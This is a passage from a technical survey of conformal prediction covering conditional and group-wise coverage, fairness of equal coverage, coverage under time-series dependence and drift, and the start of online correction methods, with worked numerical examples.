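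A second bound from Colombo replaces 1 − α/δ with 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ), where V is the variance of coverage across inputs. If V is 0.01, the bound rises from 50% to 65%. But V is hard to estimate. Colombo estimates coverage around each input from the hit rate among its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the sample size, which is about five for a dataset of crime rates in US communities. Even if coverage were 95% everywhere, a hit rate among five neighbours would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5, or 0.0095. Colombo's estimates of V for four conformal methods on this dataset range from 0.007 to 0.010, so they do not show that any method is better than the others or that any has uneven coverage.

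The choice of score strongly affects how unevenly coverage varies across inputs, and making sets as small as possible on average can make the unevenness worse. Lei and Wasserman give an example in which X and Y are independent standard normal variables, so X carries no information about Y. The smallest region of the plane with 90% probability is a disc of radius 2.15. At X = 0, the disc gives a prediction interval for Y from −2.15 to 2.15, which has 97% coverage. When X is below −2.15 or above 2.15, the prediction set is empty. The interval from −1.64 to 1.64 would have given 90% coverage at every input.

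Scores that adapt to the input, such as conformalized quantile regression or the error divided by an estimate of the input's difficulty, aim to avoid such failures. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) lists common ways to estimate difficulty, including the distance from the training data and a second model trained to predict the first model's error. Sun warns that these estimates can be unstable and have no direct relation to the quantiles of the outcome. Good estimates may make coverage nearly even, but the guarantee remains marginal. Adaptive scores do not always improve the results. In Colombo's experiment on a dataset of aerofoil noise, conformalized quantile regression produced intervals with an average length of 21.0, against 14.2 for the plain absolute error, and its estimate of V was no lower.

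### Limiting the average size of the conditional error

Let m(x) be the chance of a miss at input x, given the data already drawn. Marginal coverage keeps the average of m(X) at or below α, while coverage for every input would keep its maximum there. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, study the targets in between,

E[m(X)ᵏ] ≤ αᵏ.

A larger k gives more weight to high miss rates. Suppose α = 0.1 and a method always misses for 10% of patients and never for the rest. It meets the target for k = 1, which is marginal coverage, but fails for k = 2 because the average of m(X)² is 0.1, above the limit of α² = 0.01.

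Lee and Ren call this target hard to reach for k = 2 and above when each input has only one outcome. In the pool argument, each input has a single outcome, so m(x) is 0 or 1 and equals its square. The condition for k = 2 then requires a marginal miss rate of at most α², and the same bound holds under P. With α = 10%, marginal coverage would have to be at least 99%, which for normal noise means intervals 5.15 standard deviations wide instead of 3.29.

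Their solution is to control miss rates averaged over neighbourhoods. A weight function w, for example a bell-shaped bump centred on some patient, gives most weight to similar patients. The weighted miss rate is m_w = E[w(X)m(X)]/E[w(X)]. The user chooses a distribution from which to draw w, perhaps by centring the bump on a random patient, and the method aims for E[m_w²] ≤ α². For k = 2 it works as follows:

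1. Divide the calibration cases into pairs and draw a weight function for each pair.
2. For each possible threshold, compute the weighted share of pairs in which both cases are misses. A pair's weight is the product of its two cases' weights.
3. Use the smallest threshold at which this share, with a small-sample correction, is at most α².

Pairs are useful because the chance that two independent cases both miss is the square of the chance that one does. The guarantee holds for any finite sample size and any data distribution, if the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution and the weights are non-negative with a known upper limit. Strictly, it applies to a version of m_w that replaces E[w(X)] with an estimate from the training inputs.

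It follows that the weighted miss rate m_w is at least ε with probability at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 0.1, the chance that it is 20% or more is at most 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3. This probability is over both the data and the choice of w, so it can exceed the bound for a particular calibration set. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 because higher values need much more data to give intervals of practical width.

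The method changes only the threshold, so it cannot narrow the intervals for easy inputs while widening them for hard ones. In one of Lee and Ren's simulations, the input is uniform between 0 and 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for inputs up to 8 and 5 for inputs above 8. If the target is 80%, the score is the absolute error and the mean is estimated perfectly, a single threshold would cover about 93% of cases below 8 and 28% of those above. In the simulation, ordinary split conformal prediction had high miss rates for some inputs. The new method lowered miss rates at most inputs by widening the intervals everywhere. When Lee and Ren switched to a score based on estimated quantiles, the two methods gave similar sets and both had low miss rates across the inputs, so the better score removed most of the need for the stricter threshold.

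The width of the bumps also affects how closely the weighted miss rates reflect those of individual patients. In another simulation, with ten input variables between 0 and 5, the narrowest bump had a bandwidth of 5. Two random points in that space are typically about 6.5 apart, and a case that far from the centre still gets 43% of the maximum weight, so the weighted miss rates are averages over much of the population. Narrower bumps would bring them closer to individual miss rates, but few pairs would have both cases near the centre, so the threshold could become very large.

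### Whether individual coverage is the right aim

Input-conditional coverage depends on which features the clinic records. Suppose its intervals contain the true outcome for 90% of 40-year-old women, and it then starts recording a gene that 80% of them carry. It might find coverage of 100% among carriers and 50% among the others. The intervals have not changed, but they no longer reach 90% coverage for each recorded input. If the recorded features completely determined the outcome, a fixed interval would be either always right or always wrong for each input, so reaching 90% coverage for every input would require 100% coverage.

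Adding an irrelevant feature can also make it impossible to guarantee coverage for every input. A clinic that records only sex and age in years has a few hundred possible inputs, each with positive probability, so with enough data it can guarantee coverage for each. If it adds the exact time of arrival, no two patients share an input and the impossibility theorem applies, even though arrival time is medically irrelevant. The clinic can avoid this by leaving arrival time out when it calibrates.

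There is still good reason to aim for conditional coverage. A doctor who can see that a patient lacks the gene should not rely on a 90% coverage figure when coverage for patients without it is 50%. Such differences also appear in real data. Vovk tested a spam filter with a 5% target miss rate and found that the average miss rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many, and anyone using the filter could see which group a message belonged to.

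The relevant features are those that the decision-maker can see and that affect how often the intervals fail. Choosing them requires knowledge of the subject. Barber and colleagues suggest that patients want accuracy among people similar to themselves and would not worry about arbitrary subgroups of dissimilar people. They show that intervals can still be informative when the guarantee covers only a sufficiently simple family of subgroups, chosen in advance.

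## Guaranteeing coverage within groups named in advance

The simplest subgroups are ones that do not overlap, such as age bands. The user sorts the calibration cases by group, runs split conformal prediction separately within each, and gives a new patient the threshold of their own group. Within a group, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the rank argument applies unchanged, and coverage is at least 1 − α in every group at any sample size. The method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids of rectangles. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call the result group-balanced coverage.

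The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration data. With 100 calibration patients, a group that makes up 10% of the population contributes about ten. A 90% target requires at least nine, but about 32% of the time the group has eight or fewer, and every patient in it then gets a set containing all possible outcomes. Ten patients are enough for a finite threshold, but its coverage varies widely from one calibration set to another.

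Combining attributes makes this worse. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) explains that the number of combinations to calibrate for is the product of the numbers of categories. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, and each needs its own nine cases. A clinic could instead guarantee coverage for each of the 13 original groups, but every patient belongs to three of them, so the clinic would need a rule for combining their thresholds.

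### Using the largest threshold

Barber and colleagues use the most cautious threshold that applies to the patient:

1. Choose a family of groups, including the whole population, and a minimum share δ.
2. Discard any group with clearly fewer than δn of the n calibration cases.
3. Compute a threshold from the scores in each remaining group, at a level stricter than 1 − α by 1/n.
4. Give a new patient the largest threshold among the groups that contain them.

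The procedure guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α within every group in the family that has probability at least δ, for any data distribution. A patient in a group never gets a threshold lower than the group's own, and the extra 1/n allows for the chance that step 2 wrongly discards the group.

The drawback is coverage above the target. Suppose the threshold is 6 mmHg for women and 9 mmHg for under-25s. Women under 25 get 9 mmHg, which pushes coverage among women as a whole above 90%. More data would not remove this excess, because it comes from taking the maximum.

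The family can also be so rich that the guarantee becomes useless. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. A family of 13 groups has a VC dimension of at most 3, since picking out every subset of four points takes 16 groups. With d numerical inputs, the family of all balls, each containing the patients within some distance of a central point, has a VC dimension of d + 1.

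If the family can pick out every subset of almost every set of 2n + 2 points, the lower bound on interval length is the same as for arbitrary subgroups. This result requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data, not only independent draws. With 500 data points, the family of balls meets the condition once there are 1,001 input variables, which is not unusual for genetic data. If the VC dimension is far below δn/(ln n)², the method's intervals nearly match those the same rule would give if the true distribution were known. For 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, δn/(ln n)² is about 12, but the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant, so a clinic cannot use it to check whether its data suffice.

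### Coverage as a family of weighted averages

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid the maximum by fitting all the groups' thresholds together. They start from the fact that coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. When f is 1 everywhere, the equation describes marginal coverage. When f is 1 for women and 0 for men, the men drop out and the equation describes coverage among women. No useful method can satisfy it for every f, so the user picks a family of functions for which it must hold. For named groups, this family consists of weighted sums of the groups' indicator functions.

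The threshold takes the same form, with one number β_G for each group G. A patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the groups they belong to. The method fits these numbers by minimising the pinball loss, which for a 90% target charges 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. With a single group, the minimum is at the 90% quantile. For a new patient, the steps are:

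1. Take a candidate outcome y and add its score to the n calibration scores.
2. Fit the numbers β_G to all n + 1 cases.
3. Include y in the prediction set if its score does not exceed the fitted threshold for this patient.

The guarantee follows from the fact that no small change in β_G can lower the loss at its minimum. Raising β_G costs α for each case in G whose score is below the threshold and saves 1 − α for each case above it. These balance when a share α of the cases in G, including the new one, lies above. Since the new case is exchangeable with the others, its chance of being a miss is also α. Scores exactly on the threshold upset the balance slightly, and they count as covered. For independent data, the result is

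1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X), given X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)).

Only the upper bound needs a further assumption, which is that the scores have a continuous distribution at each input. With 13 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 91.3%. With 1,000 cases, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out very wide sets. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% coverage in each group, but it may give two identical patients different intervals.

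Gibbs and colleagues show that the method only needs to find the largest score the rule would accept, which avoids a new fit for every candidate outcome. For a plain list of groups, most of the computation is one regression followed by a quick update for each patient. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a group's coverage can be below 90% with the particular set a hospital draws.

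Gibbs and colleagues tested an extended version on the US community crime data that Colombo also used. They required exact coverage under weightings by the shares of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and fitted the other features more loosely. Over 200 random splits, coverage was on target under all four weightings, while ordinary split conformal prediction was on target only overall. The exact guarantee did not include age or median income, and the method's own diagnostics showed coverage that was too low in communities with older populations and too high in those with high median incomes.

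### Batch multivalid prediction

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) gives two algorithms for overlapping groups. One of them, BatchGCP, fits the same kind of regression, but only once and without the new case. It is simpler, and its guarantee applies with high probability to the calibration set actually drawn. But the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, plain quantile regression of this kind fell noticeably short of the target coverage when there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

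BatchMVP adds a second condition, that coverage should also be right among group members who receive the same threshold. Without it, a method could reach 90% among women by giving some of them needlessly wide intervals and others intervals that are too narrow. Doctors can see how wide an interval is, so they have reason to want the 90% to hold at that width. Earlier multivalid methods handled arbitrary sequences but needed the outcome after each prediction. BatchMVP works from a fixed calibration set:

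1. Rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and round every threshold to a grid.
2. For each pair of a group and a threshold value, measure coverage among the calibration cases in that group with that threshold.
3. Find the pair with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by its share of cases, and shift its threshold to bring coverage as close to the target as the grid allows.
4. Repeat until the weighted error in every group is within a tolerance ε.

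Among cases in group G that receive threshold value v, coverage then differs from 1 − α by at most √(ε/p), where p is the probability that a case is in G and receives v. If ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.04, coverage can be off by up to five percentage points.

This holds for the data on which the algorithm runs. In theory, extending it to new cases can take far more data. With 20 groups and ε = 0.01, the worst-case theorem requires more than 10¹⁸ calibration cases, even if the scores are spread as evenly as possible. Jung and colleagues note that the algorithm stops far sooner than this theorem assumes, and they give another bound that uses the actual number of rounds. In their synthetic test, the algorithm took about 46 rounds on 15,000 calibration cases. With those figures, even the second bound is too loose to rule out any coverage error, however large.

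The measured results were much better. The first test had 20 groups based on ten yes/no features, which also affected the noise. BatchGCP came very close to 90% coverage in every group, and BatchMVP was within about one percentage point. The largest-threshold rule covered too much in nearly every group, because each person belonged to ten groups and at least one was usually noisy. The second test used California census data to predict income, with groups based on race and sex. Both algorithms again came close to the target, and the largest-threshold rule generally gave larger sets.

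BatchGCP therefore seems adequate when calibration cases far outnumber groups. Otherwise, adding the new case to the fit is worth the extra computation.

### Failures that an average conceals

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of vision-language models: CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models match images to text, so they can, without further training, sort images into classes that a user names in words. Sharma and Dutta calibrated thresholds for 90% coverage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes.

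Marginal coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three. But between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. With 50 drawings per class, a class with true coverage of 90% would rarely fall below 70% by chance.

The drawings differ from the calibration photographs, so this result reflects both distribution shift and averaging. CLIP's results on other image collections help separate the two effects.

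| Calibration images | Test images | Marginal coverage | Worst-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | Food photographs | 90% | 80% |
| Car photographs | Car photographs | 90% | 18% |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs | 90% | About 20% |
| Car photographs | Blurred car photographs | 86% | 17% |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet drawings | 86% | 0% |

Guaranteeing only marginal coverage can leave a class with coverage of about 20% when some classes are much harder than others (second and third rows). CLIP identified only 64% of the cars correctly, compared with 88% of the food, where coverage was nearly even across classes. Distribution shift lowers marginal coverage and can also cause many more classes to fail. With OpenCLIP, 52% of food classes fell below the chance limit on blurred photographs, compared with 1% on clear ones.

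The usual remedy, Mondrian calibration, also fails under shift. Because a class is a group based on the outcome, the method gives each candidate label its own threshold. Calibrating this way on photographs raised worst-class coverage on other photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but left it at zero on the drawings. The classes with poor coverage on drawings are mostly not those that are hard in photographs. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings correlated at 0.70 with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class, but at only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs of that class.

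With labelled drawings for calibration, worst-class coverage rose to about 75%. Sharma and Dutta count this as short of the target, but the problem may be almost fully fixed. If every class had true coverage of 90%, the lowest of 1,000 measurements on 50 drawings each would typically be about 74%. Smaller label budgets did worse, with 15 labels per class (15,000 in total) giving 50% to 55%. Each threshold is then the largest of 15 scores, and the worst of 1,000 such thresholds would cover only about 63% of its class, even without test noise.

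Raising the marginal coverage target to 99.9% did not ensure high coverage in every class. CLIP's prediction sets contained 453 of the 1,000 classes on average, and the worst class still had coverage of only 31%.

A similar gap appears with language models. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) drew five answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A second model scored the answers, and the prediction set kept those with scores below a threshold, with the aim of including at least one correct answer 95% of the time. With a single threshold, coverage was 95.1% overall but 79.9% in the difficulty group with the lowest coverage, out of five. They then used the method of Gibbs and colleagues to make the threshold depend on estimated difficulty, which raised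 the 79.9% to 88.5%.

The remaining shortfall does not contradict the theorem, because they fitted a smooth curve in difficulty and did not name the five groups. The conformal correction does not explain the gain, since a learned threshold without it also reached 88.5%. Keeping only the best-scored answer did nearly as well, with 96.4% overall and 86.5% in the worst group, and it used one answer per problem where the new method used 2.35. The experiment is good evidence that a single threshold works badly on hard problems, but weaker evidence for the new method.

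### Is equal coverage fair?

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equal coverage across protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex, to support fair decisions. Their example is a college that predicts applicants' later grades. Each group gets intervals that contain the true grade 90% of the time. The model can train on everyone's data, but the intervals are calibrated separately for each group. If the model is less accurate for one group, that group's intervals are wider, so the college can see how uncertain the predictions are and has a reason to collect more data. Policymakers still make the admission decision.

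*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) points out that equal coverage across groups can hide differences between them among people with the same outcome, especially at extreme values. For example, prediction intervals could contain the true income for 90% of women and 90% of men, but miss it much more often for women with low incomes than for men with low incomes.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave prediction sets to people making classification decisions and found that equalising coverage can widen the gap between groups in how well those decisions turn out. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups that are harder to classify, and larger sets are less helpful to the person choosing. Set size, and how often a set contained a single answer, correlated much more strongly with outcomes than coverage did. Cresswell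 and colleagues therefore recommend equalising one of these two measures instead of coverage.

Equal set sizes can also make coverage unequal. Suppose two equally large groups have normal prediction errors, with twice the standard deviation in the second. Giving both groups 90% coverage makes the second group's intervals twice as wide. Using the same width for both, with 90% coverage overall, gives about 99% coverage in the first group and 81% in the second. Romano and colleagues had already described intervals with both equal coverage and equal length as a landmark of truly fair treatment. In this example, only a more accurate model for the second group can achieve both.

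Until then, the choice should depend on how people use the sets. If a dose is safe only when the true value lies inside the interval, 81% coverage exposes the second group to more harm. If a person must pick one answer from a list, the length of the list may matter more. Cresswell and colleagues studied the second use in their experiments and did not test numerical intervals. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) keeps coverage as the criterion but learns the groups from data, on the grounds that equalised coverage protects only groups defined in advance.

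### Groups chosen after seeing the results

All these guarantees treat the group as fixed while the calibration set varies. Choosing a group because of its calibration scores breaks that assumption. Suppose a clinic has 100 separate groups with the same distribution of errors and ten calibration patients in each. Each group's threshold has average coverage of 90.9%. If the clinic offers predictions only to the group with the narrowest intervals, it selects the lowest of the 100 thresholds. The coverage of that threshold will typically be about 61%.

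Checking many groups for failures can make adequate coverage look too low by chance. If 100 groups all have true coverage of 90% and the clinic checks 50 new patients in each, the worst group will typically show coverage of about 78%. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to test that group again on fresh data, but is not by itself proof that its coverage is low.

Choosing the groups on one set of data and calibrating on another restores the guarantee. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split recent labelled cases into two parts. They train an audit model on one part to estimate the chance that an older classifier is right about a given input. Cutoffs on this estimate, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, define overlapping groups. They then apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to the other part, which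 played no role in choosing the groups, so coverage in each group is at least 1 − α.

The guarantee applies to the groups the audit model finds, which may not be the groups where the classifier is unreliable. For those true groups, Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker bound that depends on how many inputs the audit model puts on the wrong side of a cutoff. With a 90% target, if the audit model puts 2% of all cases on the wrong side and the true group is 20% of the population, the guaranteed coverage falls to 79%. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for calibration. The method does not help with groups that depend on the prediction set, such as the patients a clinic decides to treat after seeing their intervals.

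## What remains of the guarantee when data depend on the past

Split conformal prediction often comes close to its target coverage on time series, even though the observations are rarely exchangeable. Work since 2022 has shown why, and how much the dependence can reduce coverage. However, these results concern average coverage, which can be on target even when the misses cluster in time.

### Dependence without drift

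A series is stationary if all stretches of the same length have the same joint distribution, regardless of when they start. Even a stationary series is not exchangeable if neighbouring scores are more alike than distant ones.

Predictors that use recent observations add dependence to the scores, even when the data are independent. Suppose the outcomes are independent draws, and a naive model predicts that each will equal the one before. The errors at steps 5 and 6 are Y₅ − Y₄ and Y₆ − Y₅, so an extreme Y₅ tends to make both large.

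Coverage is lost at the step of the rank argument that uses exchangeability. Among the n calibration scores and the new one, the n + 1 − k largest are called "high", where k is the rank of the threshold. Ignoring ties, the set misses exactly when the new score is high. At most a share α of the n + 1 scores are high, whatever the data, so a score at a randomly chosen position is high with probability at most α. Under exchangeability, the same bound holds for the new score. In a dependent series, a large score in the middle tends to have large neighbours on both sides, which may outrank it. The newest score has neighbours on one side only, so fewer scores tend to outrank it when it is large, and it is high more often.

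Barber and Pananjady measured this loss on a moving-average process of order t, in which the noise at each step is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal shocks. Noise terms more than t steps apart share no shocks, so they are independent. The predictor was the true regression function, so each score was the size of the noise. With a 90% target and a million trials per setting, coverage met the target at t = 0 and fell below it at every other order tested. The loss looked proportional to t/n.

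### The switch coefficient

To explain this pattern, Barber and Pananjady compare the last position with each of the others. Write N = n + 1 for the total number of scores, S(i) for the score at step i, and τ for the length of a gap. For each position k from 1 to N − τ − 1, they form two shorter sequences:

A = (S(1), …, S(N − τ − k), S(N − k + 1), …, S(N))

B = (S(k + τ + 1), …, S(N), S(1), …, S(k))

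A and B each leave out τ consecutive scores. A keeps the remaining scores in order and ends with the newest one, while B puts the later of the two remaining pieces first and ends with S(k). With ten scores, k = 3 and τ = 5, A is scores 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and B is scores 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. For larger k, A and B are unbroken runs of N − τ scores that end with S(N) and S(k), respectively.

The switch coefficient Ψ(k, τ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of A and B, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is zero for exchangeable scores. It is also small for a stationary series whose dependence fades within τ steps, because A and B then both look like two unrelated pieces of the same lengths. If Ψ̄(τ) is the average over all N positions, a pretrained model without memory has

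coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ)].

The first term accounts for leaving out τ scores, which can move the new score's rank by at most τ places. The second accounts for the switch. After the switch, the last score is S(k), and averaging over k recovers the count that holds for any data.

For the moving average, Ψ̄(t) is zero, so the loss is at most t/(n + 1), which matches the simulated pattern. With t = 10 and n = 1,000, coverage is at least 89%. Barber and Pananjady also bound the switch coefficient by 2β(τ), where β(τ) is a standard measure of dependence called the β-mixing coefficient. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of two parts of the series separated by τ steps and the one they would have if they were independent. For a model that uses the last L observations, the loss in a stationary series is at most

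min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)].

In the same example, a model that looks back 20 steps could lose about three percentage points of coverage instead of one. If the model was trained on the start of the same series, the first calibration scores depend on the training data, and a further term accounts for this dependence.

The mixing bound cannot be improved by much. For a 90% target and a model without memory, Barber and Pananjady construct stationary series whose loss of coverage is at least 22.5% of the loss the bound allows.

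*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier bound whose first term is of order √(τ/n) instead of τ/n. With τ = 10 and n = 1,000, that term is ten percentage points instead of one, before constants and logarithmic factors. The paper's experiments suggested that the actual loss of coverage was smaller than this. In a simulated series where each value is λ times the previous one plus independent noise, coverage with a 90% target stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99. It fell to 81% at λ = 0.999, where even values 1,000 steps apart have a correlation of 0.37.

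### Dependence that never mixes

Mixing coefficients are hard to work out for a real series, and they can be large even when the dependence is harmless. Consider a series that halves its previous value at each step and adds 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss. The effect of each toss halves at every step and soon becomes negligible. But every past toss can be read from the binary digits of the current value, so today's value can be recovered exactly from the value a thousand steps later. The mixing and switch coefficients therefore equal 1 at every gap, and the bounds above guarantee no coverage.

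Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, replace mixing with the functional dependence measure, which measures how much the series would change j steps later if one random shock were redrawn and all the others kept. For the coin-toss series, the change is at most 2⁻ʲ. Their theorems cover this series and some series with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. The paper also shows that interval lengths approach those of the ideal intervals built from the true quantiles.

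In exchange, the fitted quantiles must converge to the true ones as the training data grow, so coverage again depends on the quality of the model. In simulations with a 90% target, coverage stayed between 89% and 91% for all four types of dependence, including the coin-toss series. But the regression model had the correct form, so these simulations do not test coverage with a poor model. A companion paper by the same three researchers avoids the convergence requirement by assuming that the model was trained on independent data.

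### Slow drift

All these results are for stationary series. For data whose distribution changes gradually, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives older cases less weight. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and the new case gets weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1). The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the threshold is infinite.

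Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole score sequence and its distribution after the i-th score and the new one trade places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢdᵢ.

If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The loss of coverage then depends on how much each past case's distribution differs from the new case's, and on how much weight that past case gets.

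If this distance grows by at most ε per step into the past, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is two percentage points, compared with ten for equal weights on 1,000 cases. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the bound is ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, that is 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old cases faster but leaves too little data. At ρ = 0.9, a 90% target always gives an infinite threshold, because the new case alone has more than a tenth of the total weight.

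Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting transfers between two states. At a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted method covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary method's coverage rose to 89.9%, so its shortfall came from the time order.

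The bound can be very loose under strong short-term dependence. If the scores change smoothly, swapping the newest one with a score from 500 steps earlier creates a visible jump at each position, so the distance dᵢ is large even if the series is stationary and actual coverage is close to 90%. Giving recent scores more weight hardly helps, because moving a score even a few dozen steps creates a visible jump. The switch coefficient avoids this problem because it is based on moving whole stretches of the series and leaving a gap where they would otherwise meet.

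*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) treats drift and dependence together by calibrating on a moving window of recent scores. A longer window reduces random error but includes more outdated scores. If the distribution changes at a bounded rate, the best window length grows as the two-thirds power of the series length, so a series eight times as long needs a window four times as long.

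### Calm and turbulent spells

Suppose a series is calm 75% of the time and turbulent 25% of the time, and a fixed threshold covers 98% of outcomes in calm periods and 66% in turbulent ones. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation about 2.4 times as large in turbulent periods would give these figures. Marginal coverage is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 66% = 90%, which equals the 90% target.

In a turbulent spell of 20 steps, a user who trusts the 90% figure expects two misses, but the actual expected number is 0.34 × 20 = 6.8. Over 60 calm steps, the user expects six misses and gets about one. If every miss does the same harm, the total harm over both periods is about what the user expected. But a system that can survive three misses in a row and not five is in danger in every turbulent spell.

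More calibration data would not close the coverage gap between the two states. As n grows, the bounds on lost coverage shrink towards zero, and the threshold approaches the value that gives 98% coverage in one state and 66% in the other. The theorems of Barber and Pananjady hold for this series, and the marginal guarantee holds up to a small loss.

The user could partly predict periods of low coverage from recent misses. Suppose turbulent spells last 20 steps on average and calm ones 60, each with a constant chance of ending at each step. When a miss occurs, there is an 85% chance that the series is turbulent at that step, and coverage at the next step is only 72%.

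Bunched misses also make coverage harder to check. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, ask whether 85% coverage in a test period is evidence against a 90% target. For n calibration steps and m test steps that directly follow them, they show that measured coverage has a standard error of about

σ√(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² is the variance of a single hit (1 for covered, 0 for missed) plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later hits. Independent hits at 90% coverage have σ = 0.3. In the two-state series, σ is about 0.79. With 1,000 calibration steps and 500 test steps, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points instead of 1.6. A reading of 85% is three standard errors below the target if hits are independent, but only 1.2 in the two-state series, so it is weak evidence that anything is wrong. In practice σ has to be estimated, which Zhai and colleagues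 do by comparing hit rates between blocks of the calibration data. Under very long memory the normal approximation itself fails, and they provide a different test.

### Coverage given the recent past

The user in a turbulent spell would want

P(Yₜ ∈ Cₜ, given everything observed before the set is issued) ≥ 1 − α

at every step. This would not require 90% coverage on the first step of a turbulent spell, which nobody can foresee, but it would require wider sets once the errors had grown.

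No useful method can guarantee this for every series. The impossibility result for individual inputs, which Tibshirani and colleagues derive from testing theory, applies here because independent draws are one kind of time series. The limit is stricter if the distribution may also shift without warning. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) considers any method whose set at some step is always bounded. For every ε between 0 and 1, there is a shifted process that looks the same as the original until that step's outcome arrives, and under which the set's miss rate is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The shifted process can make the outcome so extreme that the bounded set almost never contains it.

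Existing methods therefore add assumptions. The mildest approach is to define a few states of the recent past and calibrate separately in each. Oliveira and colleagues prove approximate coverage within such groups for stationary, mixing series, provided the family of groups is simple enough and no group is too rare. They tested this on minute-by-minute financial returns with a 90% target, classing a minute as volatile if the standard deviation of the previous ten returns exceeded a cutoff. For the euro–dollar exchange rate, coverage in volatile minutes was 87.6% with 500 calibration points (counted before selecting the volatile ones) and 89.9% with 5,000. In the two-state series, this approach would fix most of the problem if recent errors reliably indicate the state.

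Using named states requires sharp boundaries between them. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) instead weight past errors by how closely their inputs resemble the current one. For stationary series that meet certain regularity conditions, they bound the gap between actual and target coverage at each input. Similar inputs become scarce as the number of variables grows, so they suggest computing the weights from a few important variables chosen in advance. For the two-state series, one of these would have to be a measure of recent volatility.

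Other methods rely on a model that converges to the truth. Oliveira and colleagues describe one by Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu that rearranges the data in blocks, which preserves the dependence within each block. Its guarantee for non-exchangeable data requires a score that converges to an ideal one and data that are strongly mixing, which is a weaker condition than β-mixing. EnbPI, by Xu and Xie, averages models trained on resampled data and calibrates on a sliding window of recent errors. It also needs a consistent model. Sun lists its coverage as approximate, under the assumption that the errors are stationary and strongly mixing.

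Even a model that predicts the average outcome perfectly can fail to give 90% coverage at each step. In the two-state series, its errors are stationary and mixing, but a long calibration window would still give 98% coverage in calm periods and 66% in turbulent ones. Reaching 90% at each step requires a model of how the whole distribution of the outcome, including its spread, depends on the past. Online methods, which adjust the sets after each hit or miss, don't need such a model, but they guarantee only long-run coverage.

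## Correcting the sets online

A run of misses is a sign that the current sets are too small, whatever the cause. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit, so it requires each outcome before it can issue the next set.
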